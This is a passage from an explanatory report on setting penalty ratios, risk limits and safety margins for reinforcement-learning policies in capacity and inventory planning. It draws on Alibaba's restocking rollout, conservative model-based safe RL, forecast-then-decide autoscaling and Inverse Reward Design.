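where $g$ is the resource limit, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of use and $z$ the same number as in the critical-ratio formula, for a critical ratio of $1-\delta$. On a machine with 100 processor cores and a standard deviation of 10, a risk of 10% allows average use of 87 cores. A risk of 1% allows 77, and a risk of 0.1% allows 69.

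The Microsoft team report three- to fourfold improvements in efficiency and safety in many of their tests. They also found that hard constraints, which allow no risk, wasted substantially more resources. This is plausible because a provider that had to cover every conceivable peak could hardly oversubscribe at all.

Choosing a risk is equivalent to choosing a penalty ratio, since a 10% risk corresponds to a ratio of 9 and a 1% risk to a ratio of 99. The margin also depends on demand being normally distributed. With the long-tailed demand described earlier, a service that held 147 units to keep its risk at 1% would run short in 3.6% of hours.

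The mathematics of *COIN* can also add margin, because it makes the problem solvable by replacing the original constraint with stricter ones. Any policy that meets these also meets the original, but they rule out some leaner policies that would have been safe enough.

### Allowing for errors in the model

Some policies learn from a simulator that is itself learned from data. The simulator may underestimate shortages, especially in situations that are rare in the data. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) deal with this in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* by adding an allowance to each predicted cost. In small problems the allowance is $\kappa/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the situation appears in the data and $\kappa$ sets the degree of caution.

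Suppose the limit in the running example is 0.95 missing units and $\kappa$ is 2. With 25 observations, the allowance is 0.4, so the predicted shortfall can be at most 0.55 units, which requires a capacity of about 131. With 400 observations, the allowance is 0.1 and the required capacity is about 127. The extra margin covers uncertainty from limited data, so it shrinks as data accumulate.

Ma and colleagues proved that a large enough allowance keeps the policy's real costs within the limit with high probability. But the allowance in the proof can be so large that no policy qualifies. They therefore adjust $\kappa$ during training, using nearly the same rule as for a multiplier: they raise it when real costs exceed the limit and lower it when they don't.

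In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, this adaptive version never broke the limit and came close to the best possible reward. Every version with a fixed, positive $\kappa$ sometimes broke the limit and earned less. On a simulated running robot with a speed limit, the adaptive version broke the limit in about 2 of 100 training episodes, while PPO with a multiplier did so in about 108 of 1,000 and finished with a similar reward. With $\kappa$ fixed at 10, the robot hardly learned to run. The feedback can correct for an allowance that is too large but not for a limit that is too strict.

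### How Alibaba avoided pricing a shortage

Alibaba's restocking program is the largest test of a different approach. Its reward weighs the stockout rate against the average waiting time, because Xie and colleagues could not easily put a price on a missing or leftover item. Managers set business objectives in the company's operating system, which turns them into weights for the reward.

The team also built knowledge about ordering into the policy. Its network outputs an order-up-to target instead of the number of units to order, as an ordinary network would. The policy then orders whatever is missing after counting the units already on their way. The network builds the target from short- and long-term past demand, short- and long-term forecasts, and a constant, and sets how much each one counts. The same policy can therefore handle a product that sells 10 units a week and one that sells 10,000.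 The network could in principle learn to undo both the order-up-to rule and the way the target is built, so these structures guide the training without ruling out any order.

Maggiar and colleagues tried a gentler alternative, penalizing a policy for breaking rules that the best policy is known to follow. At high penalties and long delivery times, the average reward fell slightly, partly because training slowed. The designer also has to choose the size of that penalty.

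In a test on 5,000 product histories, Alibaba compared versions of DDPG trained on the same reward. The version without either structure had a share of out-of-stock days 10.1 percentage points higher than the version with both, and it held stock 6.1 days longer. The penalty weight was identical, so the difference came from training. Each version had only ten rounds of tuning, and more tuning might have narrowed the gap.

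The runner-up policy came from a different training method, which calculates directly how each order affects the total cost. It ran out of stock on 2.2 percentage points more days than the best version of DDPG, but its stock waited 2.8 days less. Alibaba's weight treated one point of stockouts as equal to about two days of waiting, so DDPG won. With a weight below about 1.3 days per point, the other policy would have won.

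The first real trial, in July 2024, covered a tenth of imported products. Compared with the change in the other imported products, stockouts fell by 0.83 percentage points and waiting time by 9.5 days. Alibaba chose the trial products because they had problems, so the gains are probably larger than a random sample would have shown.

In April 2025 Alibaba extended the policy to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. Too few products remained under the old policies for a direct comparison, so it simulated what those policies would have done with the actual delivery times. Average waiting time was one day shorter under the new policy for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no distinguishable difference in stockouts. Among domestic products, the reduction ranged from 0.6 days for the slowest sellers to 4.0 days for the fastest.

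Alibaba estimates that this removed 350 million yuan of inventory, 7% of an assumed total of 5 billion, and saves about 13 million yuan a year in capital costs. Waiting time for imported products was 20% lower in July and August 2025 than a year earlier, though many other things could have changed in that year.

Holding less stock without more stockouts is an improvement whatever weight each is given, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also observes. The old policies must therefore have held some excess stock, or held stock in the wrong products at the wrong times. This conclusion depends on how small a change in stockouts the comparison could detect. At Alibaba's own weight, a rise in stockouts of half a percentage point would cancel the gain on imported products, and a rise of one point would cancel it on domestic ones.

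The rollout does not show whether two days per point is the right weight. The new policy holds too little stock if lost customers make a point of stockouts worth six days, and too much if a point is worth half a day. The results are consistent with either case, because the old and new policies could both hold too little or both hold too much. To find out, Alibaba would have to measure what customers do after they find a product sold out.

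### Forecast first, then decide

Instead of putting a penalty weight in the reward, designers can use an unbiased forecast and apply the asymmetry only at the decision, which also avoids adding margins twice. An auditor can check the forecast without knowing any penalty. For example, the actual value should fall below the forecast median in about half of all hours and below the 0.9 quantile in about nine tenths of them.

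*Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (2026) uses an inventory problem in which this split gives the exact optimum, which is to order up to the critical-ratio quantile. Changing the penalties changes the quantile but not the forecast, so the forecasting model doesn't need to be retrained.

The same problem shows how a multiplier can reduce spare capacity. When many products share a warehouse, the paper turns the storage limit into a charge on every unit held. In the running example, adding a charge of 1 per unit to the usual penalties lowers the best capacity from 126 to 117, and a charge of 4 lowers it to 100.

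The autoscaler *BACC* (2026) applies the split to cloud services. It first corrects its demand forecast, then provides enough copies of the service to keep the risk of a violation at a chosen level. That level depends on how much of the period's fixed violation budget is left.

Suppose such a budget lets the service run short in 10% of hours, or 72 hours in a 30-day month. If it has run short in only 20 hours by the middle of the month, the operator can accept a shortage risk of about 14% in each remaining hour and hold 121 units. If it has run short in 60 hours, the operator can accept only 3% and has to hold 137. The implied penalty ratio is about 6 in the first case and 29 in the second. Changing the ratio this way makes sense if the operator loses money only when it misses a monthly target. If each shortage harms customers equally whenever it occurs, the ratio should not depend on how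 many shortages came earlier in the month.

Separating the forecast from the decision works less well when decisions have lasting effects. When deliveries are slow and customers leave rather than wait, no single quantile of demand gives the best order. Some of Alibaba's older policies forecast demand and then optimized the order, and the learned policy that replaced them needed less stock. Designers still need a ratio, though it is now one visible number that they can change quickly.

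### Treating the written reward as evidence

The remaining approach is to allow that the written reward may be wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume the designer chose a reward that produced good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. Any other reward that would have produced similar behaviour in those situations is then about equally likely to be the true one.

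In one example, a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The designer tests it on maps with grass and dirt paths and doesn't consider lava. Those maps had no lava, so a reward that heavily penalizes lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one the designer wrote. The robot can therefore treat the correct penalty for lava as unknown. In simulations, a robot that planned for the worst plausible reward avoided lava far more often than one that followed the written reward literally.

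The idea also applies to a penalty ratio. Suppose a designer set a ratio of 9 and tested it on a service that could add capacity only in blocks of 50 units. As calculated earlier, every ratio from about 5.3 to 1,250 leads to the same 150 units, so the test gives almost no evidence about which of them the designer wanted. If the service can later add single units, the best capacity could be anywhere from 120 to 163.

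Planning for the worst case then adds its own margin. If the penalty for a spare unit is fixed at 1, the worst case is a penalty of 1,250 for each missing unit, and the policy holds 163 units. If the true ratio is 9, the average penalty is then 63 instead of 35. But if the penalty for a missing unit is fixed at 9, with the same range of ratios, the worst case is a high penalty for each spare unit, and the policy holds only 120. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also encountered this problem and concluded that a cautious planner needs a reference point for comparing rewards.

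A cautious robot can assume one worst reward for a whole journey or a different worst reward at every step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the second because it was less affected by errors in their calculations, although it is more conservative. They acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold.

They expect that asking the designer further questions will be a better use of this uncertainty. In the capacity example, the operator could be asked to choose between 120 and 163 units, given the expected shortages and idle units for each. The answer would rule out much of the range, so the policy would not have to hedge against ratios that nobody wants.
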